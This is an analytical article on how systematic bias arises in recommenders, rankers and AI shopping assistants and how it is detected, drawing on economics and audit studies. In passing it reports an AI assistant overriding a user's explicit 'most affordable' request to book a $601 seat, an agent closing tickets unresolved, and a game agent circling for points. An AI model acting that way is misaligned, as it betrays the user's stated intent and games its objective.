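# Unintended bias in algorithms that act for people: how it arises and how it is detected

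## When does an algorithm fail the person it acts for without anyone intending it?

*Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay et al., 2026) describes a single test run in which a simulated traveller asked an AI assistant for the most affordable airfare to Chicago. The assistant, which could read the traveller's email, recommended a $601 business-class seat although a $91 economy ticket was available. Nobody had told it to favour the more expensive ticket or to consider the traveller's wealth.

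Unintended bias is a systematic skew in an algorithm's choices that its makers did not choose and the party it serves does not want. One odd ticket would not establish a skew, but the same one appeared across the experiments. Outside travel, feed-ranking systems decide which posts a reader sees first, hospitals use software to identify the patients who need help soonest, and AI assistants have begun to shop for people. A person who delegates such a choice usually sees the selected option and few of the rejected ones, so a skew can persist for a long time without complaint.

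The terms "agent" and "principal" come from economics. Ross, in *The Economic Theory of Agency*, describes an agency relationship as one in which an agent acts for a principal in some domain of decisions. Arrow, in *The Economics of Agency*, reduces the agent's part to choosing among alternative actions, which software can do. Here, a principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an algorithm ought to act, and an algorithmic agent is software that chooses or acts for a principal.

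Identifying the principal takes some care. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic account of AI agents as market participants, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) count any party that deploys an agent as a principal. This includes a consumer with a shopping assistant, but also a shop whose service agent answers customers. On that definition, a customer who chats with the shop's agent is not its principal. The person harmed may be someone else. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust*, a principal-agent account in the journal Philosophy & Technology, Dowding and Taylor (2024) mention a police force that bases its decisions on historically biased crime data. The force uses the algorithm, and the people it targets bear most of the harm. The force may also lose if it wanted accurate predictions, but that is a separate loss. Dowding and Taylor call harm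 to outsiders an externality and harm to the algorithm's own users, as in the traveller's case, an internality.

### Software has no interests of its own

The textbook agent is a person with something to gain. Dowding and Taylor use the example of a car mechanic. The customer wants good work at a low price, but the mechanic wants profit and can bill for unneeded repairs because the customer cannot watch the work. Jensen and Meckling (1976) defined the agency costs of such relationships in *Theory of the Firm*, which dealt with company managers and owners. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) restates the components of these costs: what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees of good conduct (bonding), and the value lost because the agent's decisions still differ from those the principal would have made (residual loss).

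An algorithmic agent has nothing to gain from its decisions and simply picks whatever scores highest under a rule produced by training. Dowding and Taylor still use the word "opportunism" when an algorithm's decisions diverge from its principal's preferences, but without implying a motive. In *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024) attribute preferences to the software only in the sense that training leads it to act as though it were maximising something. They stress that a mismatch between these implicit preferences and the user's can do harm even when the software is essentially benign.

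Owners give managers shares so that managers gain when owners do, but shares can't motivate a program that has no interests of its own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that residual loss can arise without any divergence of interest, and that incentive pay can't reduce it in that case. Developers can change what training rewards, but that means repairing the scoring rule, and they must first find out what is wrong with it.

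A mechanic knows things that the customer does not, but the customer can at least ask why the car needed a new clutch. With a large learned model, Dowding and Taylor argue, often nobody has the missing information, including the engineers. In their hypothetical, a viewer thinks of himself as choosing exciting action films, while the recommender uses a better predictor of his choices: pictures of flames, smoke or damaged buildings. This rule may work well on a familiar catalogue. Over a wider range of films, it no longer matches the viewer's reasons, and the program may choose different films than he would.

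### The delegation loss

Suppose the principal would value each available option x at U(x), after price and everything else the principal cares about. The agent has no access to U. It has a learned score, Û(x), and picks the option with the highest score. Write x* for the best option by U and x̂ for the option the agent picks. Then

delegation loss = U(x*) − U(x̂)

The loss is zero when the agent picks a best option and positive otherwise. It is similar to residual loss, but measured one choice at a time. Measuring it requires knowing the agent's action, the principal's preferences and the feasible alternatives, and a receipt shows only the action. Welfare depends on the same three things in the model in *Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026), a paper on taxation when AI agents make people's choices.

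A wrong score does not always cost anything. Take two pairs of headphones worth $40 and $35 to a buyer, net of price. If the score overrates the second pair by $4, the first still wins, 40 to 39, and the buyer loses nothing. If the score overrates it by $6, the second pair wins, 41 to 40, and the buyer loses $5. More generally, let e(x) = Û(x) − U(x) be the error in the score. The agent picks x̂ only if Û(x̂) is at least as high as Û(x*), and rearranging that condition gives

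U(x*) − U(x̂) ≤ e(x̂) − e(x*)

So the loss never exceeds the difference between the two errors. A score that overrates every option by the same amount causes no loss. Small errors can cause only a small loss in any one choice, but that loss may be repeated over many choices.

In Immorlica and colleagues' model of delegated search, the user knows her own utility function u but not which options are feasible, while the agent has the feasible options but not u. She states a utility function u′, and the agent returns the option that maximises u′(x) − γ(x), where γ is a penalty the designer added to keep the agent away from problematic outcomes. The resulting objective, Û = u′ − γ, can differ from her real preferences because she stated them badly or because the penalty falls on the option she would have liked best. A user who knows both the penalty and the options can sometimes cancel the penalty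 by deliberately misstating her preferences. If she is unsure which options exist, doing this can leave her worse off.

### What the principal leaves unsaid and what the agent gets wrong

Shahidi and colleagues attribute the gap between U and Û to articulation limits and synthesis limits. Articulation limits arise because the principal cannot state everything he or she wants. For example, nobody is going to rank the entire Netflix catalogue for a recommender, even if they could in principle. Synthesis limits arise because the software may draw the wrong inference from what the principal did state, or fabricate something.

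*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* has a neat case of the first: an agent with the instruction to resolve support tickets quickly closes them unresolved. The principal is the company that runs the help desk, and it left out a condition that it took for granted. (A better reader of instructions would have filled the condition in, so the line between the two limits is not very sharp.)

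Shahidi and colleagues describe a study that shows how much an agent has to infer about the person it acts for. Workers on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research studies, wrote down what sort of tasks they like. One preferred games and puzzles and refused anything that ran over 30 minutes, paid under $10 an hour or required an audio recording. A language model could use that description to rank very different tasks, and could reasonably infer that this worker would dislike recording video as well. That guess could be wrong, since a worker who avoids audio because of a noisy flat might not mind silent video. Û, the agent's estimate of what the person wants, consists largely of such guesses. They are easier to make in some domains than in others. A home seller mostly trades price against speed, while a buyer may care about light, parks, the number of bedrooms and much else that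 he has never put into words.

Shahidi and colleagues expect the software's share of the gap to shrink as models improve, and the principal's share to persist. The flight experiments are in tension with this forecast, because "most affordable" is a fairly specific request and the larger models did no better.

### Bias, noise and steering

The error in the score is e(x) = b(x) + ε(x), where b is bias and ε is noise. Bias shifts the score in the same direction whenever a certain kind of option comes up, while noise is random and averages out to zero.

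Suppose an agent makes 100 purchases for its user, each a choice between seller A and seller B. Each seller has the better offer 50 times, and each wrong choice costs the user $5. A noisy agent errs 10 times at random, say five times in favour of each seller. A tilted agent also errs 10 times, but always in favour of A. Both agents cost the user $50, so the delegation loss does not show which one is tilted.

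The sellers can, because the noisy agent gives each of them 50 sales, while the tilted one gives A 60 and B 40. Every user of the same software gets the same tilt, so a million users would give A ten million sales it did not earn. A can also exploit the tilt by raising its price or letting its quality slip, and it will keep winning the sale until its disadvantage outweighs b.

With noise, on the other hand, repetition helps. If each purchase carries an independent 10% risk of error, a user who runs the noisy agent three times and takes the majority answer cuts that risk to 2.8%, and the expected loss over 100 purchases falls from $50 to $14. Repetition doesn't help with the tilted agent, which makes the same ten mistakes on every run. The tilt is easier to correct in one respect, because anyone who has measured b can subtract it, though someone has to suspect the tilt before they can measure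 it.

Deliberate steering is bias that the maker, operator or an advertiser adds on purpose, and it enters the score in the same place as b. Dowding and Taylor's example is an e-commerce site that directs customers towards products with higher markups. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, call developers, platforms and advertisers "shadow principals" when their aims may shape an agent's objective without the user's knowledge. Bias that somebody paid for and bias that came from training can look identical to the user, but the incentives to remove them differ. Dowding and Taylor point out that error from an opaque model sometimes hurts the company too, so both company and user have reason to want it removed, while only the user wants a profitable markup rule removed.

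Unintended bias can result from a deliberate decision. In the delegated-search model, the designer chose the penalty γ on purpose but did not intend the loss to a user whose best option it happened to penalize. That loss is unintended bias if it recurs.

In what follows, "bias" means a systematic lean in one direction, whoever it affects, though many readers will take the word to mean prejudice. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* gives the neutral sense used in machine learning, a tendency to prefer one hypothesis over another, without which no learning algorithm could be effective. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2025) adopts the philosopher Kelly's definition of bias as the violation of a symmetry standard that matters in the context, and distinguishes systematic error from unequal treatment of groups. A lean towards seller A breaks a symmetry between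 sellers but need not affect any social group. The two can also occur together, as when an assistant misreads requests in one dialect, always in the same direction, and so serves one group of users worse.

### What the principal wants

All of this takes U as given, but people disagree about what U should measure. If it measures how well the agent followed the traveller's explicit instruction, the $601 seat was a plain failure and the loss was $510. If it measures considered preference, meaning what the traveller would choose or endorse after reflection, whether the seat was a failure depends on the traveller; someone with money and an early meeting might be glad of the wider seat. If it measures welfare, meaning what is good for the traveller, the answer depends on facts that an inbox may not contain. Priyanshu and colleagues hold that an agent which overrides an explicit request acts against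 its user's intent, but they leave the effect on welfare open.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, goes through a longer list of candidates and finds a weakness in each. An algorithm that follows instructions may take them too literally. King Midas got exactly what he asked for, and a program that had learned to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in circles and never finished the race. Informed preference, close to what is here called considered preference, removes mistakes caused by ignorance or bad reasoning. But nobody can observe it directly, so someone has to infer it by correcting the choices people actually make, and a rational, well-informed person can still want something self-destructive. Welfare is a better guide where self-harm is concerned, and Gabriel thinks people agree fairly widely on its core (health, security,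 relationships and so on). But it does not settle what one person may take at another's expense, and it could let a developer decide what is good for a user who never asked.

Designers often rely on behaviour because it is the easiest evidence to collect. But a click is weak evidence. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that a person may follow a link without benefiting from it and without the choice reflecting their values. Gabriel adds that many different utility functions fit the same behaviour. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) extends the doubt to preferences generally. It argues that people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, which makes preferences useful proxies for those things but poor targets in themselves.

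Instructions have a large advantage as a standard for detecting bias because an outsider can check whether an agent followed them. If a user asks for the cheapest item on a list, there is a right answer. An agent that repeatedly breaks a clear instruction in the same direction is therefore much better evidence of bias than one that picks things its user may not have liked. Claims about a user's considered preferences or welfare need separate evidence, such as what people say about the choice a month later.

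### A perfect chooser or the person unaided

The delegation loss compares the agent with a perfect chooser, but nobody chooses perfectly. Someone deciding whether to use an agent needs instead to compare its choice with the one they would have made alone.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) treats this second comparison formally. One of its examples has two equally likely states and two options, one suited to each state. Each option is worth 1 in the state it suits and −1 in the other. A person who cannot tell the states apart expects 0 from either option. The agent's information is imperfect, but it gives the first state an 80% probability when that state is the true one and the second state 90% when the second is true, so it picks the right option in either state and gets 1.

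If the agent in their example is biased, and wrongly picks the first option in a fifth of the cases where the second state holds, its expected payoff drops to 0.8. The principal then loses 0.2 per decision compared with using a perfect chooser, but still gains 0.8 compared with guessing.

More generally, Herrmann and colleagues prove that a principal who is willing to delegate every decision to an agent needs one that is almost perfectly aligned. For a particular kind of decision, a fairly misaligned agent can still be worth using if it is better informed or has options that the principal lacks. People accept financial advisers' fees for this reason. Having more options can also make an agent less worth using, because it may run into worse problems than the principal would have met alone. The proofs assume that both parties maximise expected utility, which they admit is rarely true in practice.

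The comparison should also include the effort an agent saves. As Shahidi and colleagues put it, nobody enjoys watching an agent compile price lists for gas grills. People use agents for the result, and will sometimes accept a slightly worse choice because it saves them time. A $5 loss may be worth accepting if the better option would have taken an hour to find.

Dowding and Taylor observe that a person can often tell whether life is easier with the machine than before, but cannot judge whether it could be better still. Users therefore have little reason to complain about a biased agent that is better than no agent at all, and the bias may well remain until someone tests for it.

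## How do gaps in training data become choices the user would not make?

A recommender learns to score options from records of what people did or wrote. When those records cover some people or options poorly, the scores become biased without anyone intending it. The gaps may come from who supplied the data, what an earlier version of the system showed them, or, for language models, what people write about online.

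### Users who differ from the majority

Suppose a film service has a dubbed and a subtitled version of each title and picks one for each viewer, who is the principal. Of the viewers in its training data, 90% value dubbing at +1 relative to subtitles and 10% value it at −1, and both groups have watched dubbed films equally often. A model that fits a single value for everyone learns the average:

0.9 × (+1) + 0.1 × (−1) = +0.8

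It therefore plays the dubbed version to everybody. Viewers in the majority lose nothing, but every viewer in the minority gets −1 instead of 0, a delegation loss of 1 on each film. The service's statistics look fine because the choice is right for 90% of viewers and the average loss is only 0.1. Another million records with the same mix would make the estimate of 0.8 more precise but wouldn't change the choice.

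Even if the sample in this example is perfectly representative, fitting one value to two groups is a mistake. An unrepresentative sample makes things worse. If the real audience splits evenly but the training data came mostly from early customers who liked dubbing, the model is wrong for half of its users, yet it will still be 90% accurate on data held back from the same sample. Weighting the minority's records to match the real audience brings the pooled value to 0, which is the correct average but doesn't help the model choose for anyone. To do that, the model has to learn different values for different viewers.

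Even then the minority waits longer for good service. Many personalised systems start a new user at the average and adjust as evidence comes in. Say the average counts for as much as ten observations, and each film that a minority viewer watches gives a clear reading of −1. After n films the estimate for that viewer is

(10 × 0.8 − n) / (10 + n)

and this turns negative only at the ninth film. A majority viewer gets the right version from the first evening.

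Training data can represent items as unevenly as it represents users. *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2023) separates the natural skew in this data from the skew introduced when someone selects data for training. The distinction matters because a film with many viewings may be one that many people like, in which case a recommender should rank it highly.

### Items that users never saw

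People can only click on results they see, so click logs also have gaps. Suppose a search page shows the principal, the person searching, two equally good results. Users click on each result 20% of the time when they see it. They always see the top result but see the lower one only half the time. Over 1,000 searches, the top result gets 200 clicks and the lower one gets 100. A model that uses these click rates, 20% and 10%, to measure quality will score the top result twice as high. Dividing each rate by the chance that a user saw the result corrects this, since 20% / 1 and 10% / 0.5 both equal 20%.

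Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, turned this division into a general method for training rankers. Let r be 1 if a result is relevant to the user and 0 otherwise, let o be 1 if the user saw it, and let p be the probability of seeing it. If users click on exactly those relevant results that they see, a click means that o × r = 1. Dividing by p gives the right answer on average:

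E[o × r / p] = p × r / p = r

A click in a slot that users rarely reach therefore counts for several clicks at the top. The proof needs p to be above zero for every relevant result. It does not need perfect clicking: as long as users click on relevant results more often than on irrelevant ones, the best ranker still comes out best, given enough data. (What the method recovers is what people would have clicked on had they seen everything, which may differ from what they would endorse on reflection.)

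The team tested the method on simulated clicks, using search results that human judges had rated for Yahoo. The probability that a simulated user saw a result was one divided by its rank. A standard ranker trained on the raw clicks hardly improved with more clicks, as expected when the error is systematic rather than random. The corrected ranker approached the quality of one trained on the human ratings.

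In real use, p has to be measured. Joachims and colleagues did this on a live search engine for scientific articles by spending seven days swapping the top result with one from a random position among the first 21. The document stayed the same when it moved, so the fall in its clicks measured the effect of position alone. Users were only about 12% as likely to see a result in the least visible position as at the top. A ranker trained on clicks corrected for this effect did significantly better than the site's hand-tuned ranker in a live comparison. However, the swaps meant that some users had to look further down the page for the best result.

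### How early winners stay on top

Without the correction, a system that retrains on its own log can perpetuate a mistake. Suppose a shop ranks two items by their click rates, and item A starts on top by luck. Item B is better, because shoppers click on it 30% of the time when they see it and on A only 20%. But they see the lower slot half as often as the top one, so the log shows 20% for A and 15% for B. The shop retrains and A stays on top, with more data only increasing the model's statistical confidence in the wrong order. B would overtake A only if shoppers who saw it clicked more than 40% of the time, which is more than twice A's rate.

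If the shop ranks by total clicks, new items are at an even greater disadvantage. At 1,000 displays a week, A has 2,000 clicks after ten weeks, while an item listed in week eleven starts with none, however good it is. *Ranking with Popularity Bias* (2023) describes how such a ranker can settle on lower-quality items over better ones, even though users select better items more often.

*Evolution of Popularity Bias* (2022) identifies three factors that contribute to popularity bias in recommenders that learn from clicks. First, some items appeal to more people than others, so they would get more clicks even if recommendations were random. Second, models tend to rank an item with more logged clicks above another that the user likes equally. Third, each new model learns from clicks on the previous model's recommendations, so the error can build up. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*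 (2020) reports simulations in which this loop made popular items more popular and the rest less so. The simulations show that the loop can occur, but how much it harms a particular shop's customers depends on how good the rarely recommended items are, which is hard to judge from the shop's log.

### Where the correction fails

Very small chances of exposure make the corrected figures unreliable. Suppose users see an item in only 1% of 1,000 displays and click on it 20% of the time when they do. The log will contain about two clicks, give or take 1.4. Dividing by 0.01 gives an estimated click rate of 20%, give or take 14 points, whereas the same calculation for the top slot is off by about 1.3 points. A common remedy is to set a minimum for the chance of exposure used in the division. With a minimum of 0.1, the estimate is much steadier but averages about 2%, far below the true 20%. In their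 simulations, Joachims and colleagues found that the ranker trained on raw clicks did better than the corrected one when data were scarce. They also found that underestimating small chances could be harmful, while overestimating them did little damage.

Often p is unknown. One shortcut is to estimate it from how clicks decline down the page. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) used this method to get weights that rise from 1 for the first result to 2.51 for the tenth. But clicks also decline because better results are ranked higher, so such weights can overcorrect.

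If each item only ever appears in one position, clicks cannot separate the effect of position from the effect of relevance. In the earlier log, the top result had a click rate of 20% and the lower one 10%. If the two never trade places, the results may be equally good, with users seeing the lower slot half as often, or users may see both slots equally often, with the lower result half as good. No quantity of clicks can decide between these explanations. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, prove the equivalent for a model popular in industry, which adds a position score to a relevance score and converts the sum into a click probability. If a document appears only at rank k, one can add any amount to the position score and subtract it from the relevance score without changing any prediction. Separating the two scores requires some documents to appear at more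 than one rank, but none has to appear at every rank. It is enough if one document appears at ranks 1 and 2, another at ranks 2 and 3, and so on. Failing that, similar documents at different ranks can substitute for one document that moved.

This is a problem for good search engines, which consistently put relevant results at the top. *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (2025) points out that researchers usually test corrections on data in which position and relevance are unrelated, and that ignoring the relationship between them can make rankings worse. Hager and colleagues found no such effect when the model captured users' behaviour perfectly, but when its errors were correlated with document position, the old ranker could amplify the bias.

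### From web text to a default brand

A language model has a similar exposure problem, even if it was never trained on click logs. It is trained to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. If people online mention one brand far more often than others when they discuss running shoes, the model learns to give that brand's name a higher probability in such contexts. When a user asks only for "a good running shoe", the request contains little that would steer the model toward a different brand.

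*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) also found that models recall a fact more reliably the more often it appeared in training, and that this held within individual languages. A hotel chain that people discuss mostly in a language with little text online would therefore probably be at a disadvantage.

*LLM Biases* (2026) proposes that a model represents items that appear often in its training data slightly better early in training, and that its attention step then magnifies this lead. Attention grows exponentially with the raw score, so an item that leads by 1 gets 2.7 times as much attention, and one that leads by 3 gets about 20 times as much. The analysis covers a single attention component with a simplified training objective, so the effect remains a hypothesis for full-sized assistants.

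### The ChoiceEval audit

Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, built a test called ChoiceEval to find which options LLMs favour by default. They took nine types of consumer from marketing research, including people who care most about budget, health or convenience. They used GPT-4o to adapt each type to each of ten topics and write 23 questions for every combination, 2,070 in all, then checked the questions by hand.

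In March 2025, working from Sweden, they asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 every question in English. Newer models have since replaced all three. Each question went into a fresh chat with no information about the user. They had GPT-4o extract the first five recommendations from each answer in five separate runs, took the majority result, and had a human reviewer merge duplicates. The table shows the item that appeared most often in each model's top five and the share of answers that included it.

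| Topic | DeepSeek | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | Samsung, 100% | Samsung, 97.1% | Samsung, 91.0% |
| Wine countries | France, 100% | US, 86.1% | France, 90.4% |
| Electric cars | Tesla, 88.9% | Tesla, 92.2% | Tesla, 90.7% |
| Telecom services | Verizon, 85.5% | T-Mobile, 93.2% | Verizon, 88.0% |
| Laptops | Dell, 82.1% | Dell, 85.3% | Lenovo, 69.9% |
| Running shoes | Nike, 72.5% | Nike, 85.9% | Brooks, 69.8% |
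| Weekend getaway cities | Paris, 51.2% | Portland, 28.0% | Asheville, 30.6% |
| Universities | Stanford, 48.3% | Stanford, 64.4% | Stanford, 84.6% |
| Hotel chains | Marriott, 42.5% | Marriott, 77.2% | Marriott, 64.4% |
| Travel destinations | US, 32.3% | US, 49.2% | US, 32.6% |

On average, each model's favourite brand appeared in 71.2% of answers for Gemini, 75.9% for GPT and 70.3% for DeepSeek. A random list of five from ten equally good brands would include each brand half the time, so Samsung's 97% is less remarkable than it looks, given that its market has few large makers. But the favourites persisted when the researchers repeated the questions. Over five rounds of questions about laptops, the rank correlation between any two rounds was at least 0.952 for every model, where 1 would mean an identical order.

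Rienecker and colleagues counted how many recommendations went to American, European and Asian entities in eight of the topics, then averaged the logarithms of the American-to-European and American-to-Asian ratios. On this average, Gemini recommended about 13 American entities for each European one and GPT about 8. Against Asia, the ratios were roughly 9 and 10. DeepSeek's ratios were lower, at about 4 to 1 against Europe and 6 to 1 against Asia. The results varied widely by topic, although the paper's discussion puts the two American models near or above 7 to 1 in all comparisons. For electric cars, GPT favoured American over European makers by 3 to 1, and for smartphones it slightly favoured Asian makers. GPT's most lopsided ratio against Europe, about 140 to 1 for laptops, is weak evidence of bias because few large laptop makers are European.

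The researchers also compared the recommendations with outside rankings. The top ten universities in the 2025 QS ranking include five in Europe and four in the United States, while the models' top tens were mostly American. Nine of GPT's top ten weekend cities were American, although none of the ten cities with the most international visitors is. The city comparison is weak because weekend trips are usually short, and a popular destination such as Bangkok is too far away for someone in Sweden or Texas. The audit also never told the models where the user lived. A model that assumes the user is American might suggest Asheville, North Carolina, which is reasonable for someone in Atlanta but not for someone in Stockholm. GPT-4o also wrote the questions, and its phrasing may have implied that the user was American.

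### Did the corpus cause it?

Rienecker and colleagues suggest that the favourites come from the training text, the way models represent brands internally, and user feedback, but they did not test any of these in their audit. DeepSeek's tilt may be smaller because the model was trained on a different corpus, but its developers also tuned it differently, which could also explain the difference.

Stable answers over time also do not show that gaps in training data caused them. In *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, Żatuchin (2026) put 250 business and shopping queries to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's sonar-pro in February 2026 and again in September. How often the systems named each of 50 brands barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.994. Żatuchin, who is affiliated with the company Rankfor.AI, lists the corpus, web retrieval and tuning as possible influences on the answers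 but does not measure any of them. A model that had not been updated would give the same answers seven months later whichever of the three was responsible.

Counting words in the training text gets closer to the cause, and a few developers publish that text. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, searched the 7.4 trillion tokens (words and word fragments) behind the open OLMo models for 2,000 entities, including people, places, organisations, artworks and products. They also asked the models which of two entities was more popular. The larger model's resulting ranking correlated with the counts at an average of 0.795. Wikipedia page views, a measure of popularity outside the model, correlated with the counts at 0.755. Among rarely mentioned entities, the correlations were 0.308 for the model's ranking and 0.101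 for page views.

These results make it likely that a model's judgments of fame come largely from its corpus, but they are less decisive than the paper's title implies. The sample consisted of the most and least mentioned entities of each type, which raises the overall correlation. The comparison also omits how closely the models' judgments match page views, so the effects of corpus frequency and real popularity cannot be fully separated. A model may also identify a brand as famous without recommending it.

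There is less evidence on recommendations themselves. *Can Large Language Models Understand Preferences in Personalized Recommendation?* (2025) compared books, clothing, electronics and kitchen goods, and found that models generally matched items to users better in domains whose item names were more frequent in an open corpus. But four domains are very few, and they differ in many ways besides name frequency. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) isolated the effect of brand name by having models choose among ten skincare products that were otherwise identical. One brand was real and nine were invented, and the models picked the real one in all 670 valid trials. Because the invented brands do not appear in the corpus at all, the experiment cannot show whether models would favor a brand with a million mentions over one with ten thousand.

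The most direct test of the causal claim complicates it considerably. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories, and separately to recommend brands and pick one. In 26 categories, the most common pick differed from the most commonly named brand. For example, the models most often name Nike but pick Brooks, name Chrome but pick Firefox, and name Delta but pick Singapore Airlines. The named brands are market leaders, and most of the picks are smaller or more specialised. If frequency in training data alone decided recommendations, we would expect the leaders to be picked most often too.

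Parikh then looked for which training stage produces the picks, using three open model families with a saved copy from each stage. Pretraining on the text corpus already ties certain brands to advice. One pretrained model continued a sentence recommending a good web browser with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples, but named Chrome more often when the sentence was about a well-known browser. Fine-tuning on example answers mostly did not change the pick. The next stage, direct preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of answers with one marked as better. It raised the probability of the picked brand over the named one by 11 to 24 percentage points.

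The preference data contained hardly any brands. Parikh searched 260,000 pairs for one model family for brand advice and found the picked brand in three preferred answers and one rejected answer. Preference training also changed choices unrelated to brands. When one model had to choose a sauce, pesto's share rose from 5% after pretraining to 67%. Parikh suspects that the training passed on the preferences of the models that judged the answers. In the one family with a single judge, GPT-4o, training moved picks towards the options GPT-4o favours by 8 points, with an interval from 2 to 14.

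This is a single-author preprint, and all three model families come from one laboratory. In one family, the brands the model wrote out changed at a later stage than the probabilities did. Still, the result is hard to explain if the corpus alone determines the model's choices. The corpus probably determines which brands a model can name and associates some of them with advice, while later tuning shifts the choice among them. A developer who wanted to remove a favoured brand would then have to examine both the corpus and the tuning, and might find nothing about the brand in the tuning data.

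*Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Malthouse, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also found no consistent relation between how readily consumers think of a brand and how prominently models recommend it. The researchers asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, for brands in five categories, 40 times per model and category. The models almost never mentioned Disney's cruises, for example, although they are well known. Google search interest was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.63, but this might reflect the amount of text about a brand, its quality or current demand.

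Similar tests on commercial models are difficult because their developers keep the training text secret. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) describes a partial workaround, which uses patterns in a model's internal representations to estimate how often a term appeared in its training data. The method carried over from one model to another without any term counts from the second model's training data. It requires the model's weights, so it would work for an open-weight model with a secret corpus but not for an assistant that outsiders can only query.

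### Are users worse off?

A model's preference for a brand does not by itself imply a delegation loss, and none of these brand studies measured both what users valued and which options they had. In the skincare experiment the products had identical specifications, so on paper the user lost nothing when the model chose the familiar name. A shopper might prefer that choice, because an established brand has a reputation to protect. The nine unknown sellers have more reason to complain, but the model was not acting for them. The user would lose if the model kept choosing the familiar brand when it was more expensive or worse.

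Web access can fill gaps in a model's knowledge only if the model uses it. In a spot check by Parikh, Claude Opus 5.5 made recommendations in all 42 categories with web search available and never searched.

Users can partly offset a default by giving more detail. Malthouse and colleagues found that Craftsman drills never appeared when the request gave only the category. When the request described a user and a purpose, such as a hobbyist who needs a drill for home projects, Craftsman appeared in 35.4% of the lists. L.L.Bean hiking jackets rose only from zero to 5.4%. The models had information about both brands, since requests that borrowed phrases from the companies' marketing brought them into more than 80% of the lists. One of the jacket requests came from an imaginary teacher who wanted something tough, affordable and practical for school trips, which is roughly how L.L.Bean positions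 itself. Someone would have to compare L.L.Bean's jackets with the recommended ones on toughness, price and practicality to know whether the brand's near-absence leaves such a teacher worse off.

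## What goes wrong when quick reactions are taken for preferences?

People sometimes click on things they would rather not have seen, so a click log can misrepresent their preferences even after it is corrected for exposure. In this section, the principal is the user of a feed or recommender. The system may learn from the user's quick reactions and get their preferences wrong.

Economists have good reasons to infer preferences from choices. People lose nothing by answering a survey wrongly, but they give up money when they buy a product and time when they watch a video. If someone chose A when they could have had B, economists conclude that A was worth at least as much to them. This method, called revealed preference, lets a platform learn about millions of people without asking them anything. In April 2023, for example, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including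 retweets, replies and staying on a tweet for two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

Treating a quick reaction as a preference assumes that the person compared the options. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips without noticing. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that somebody will move it out of reach. Refilling the bowl would probably have been right if it had held salad, but the host would see a nearly empty bowl in both cases.

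### A user in two minds

Kleinberg and colleagues turn this into a model of a user and a platform. The platform's only goal is to make its users happy, but it can observe only how long they stay. Assuming this goal rules out deliberate steering, so whatever goes wrong in the model is unintended.

In the model, the user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and sees one item at a time. If an item appeals to the impulsive side, the user automatically continues to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective side decides whether to leave. The reflective side also decides whether to open the app, and its preferences count as the user's actual preferences.

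A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective side is still interested. Each item is worth v̄ to it on average and costs W, the value of doing something else with the time. Its interest survives each item with probability q, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. In the second phase the reflective side has had enough, but the impulsive side carries on after each item with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average. They are worth nothing to the reflective side and still cost W each. So

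expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected reflective value = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second expression is negative, the user stays away and both figures are zero.

The unwanted items lengthen the session and reduce its value. A change to the feed therefore raises engagement but lowers reflective value if it makes sessions longer overall and adds less value in the first phase than the extra unwanted items take away.

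Suppose v̄ = 1.5 and W = 1, so that each wanted item is worth 0.5 more than it costs.

| Feed | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Reflective value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (q = 0.9, p = 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds interest longer (q = 13/14, p = 0) | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish (q = 0.9, p = 0.8) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |

Both changes lengthen the session from 10 items to 14, so a platform that tested them on live users would find them equally good. But one raises the session's value to the user by 2, while the other lowers it by 4. If the platform keeps raising p, sessions get longer until p reaches 5/6, when they average 15 items and are worth nothing to the user. Beyond that, the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the feed with the most engagement leaves the user with zero value.

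Moreish items can also be better ones, since gripping videos are often good. If each item is worth 1.5 + 0.4p, reflective value is highest at p = 0.5, where it is 6 and the session lasts 11 items. A platform that maximises engagement would raise p to about 0.9, where sessions last nearly 19 items and the user again gets no value. Removing everything moreish would also be a mistake, because the user is better off at p = 0.5 than at p = 0.

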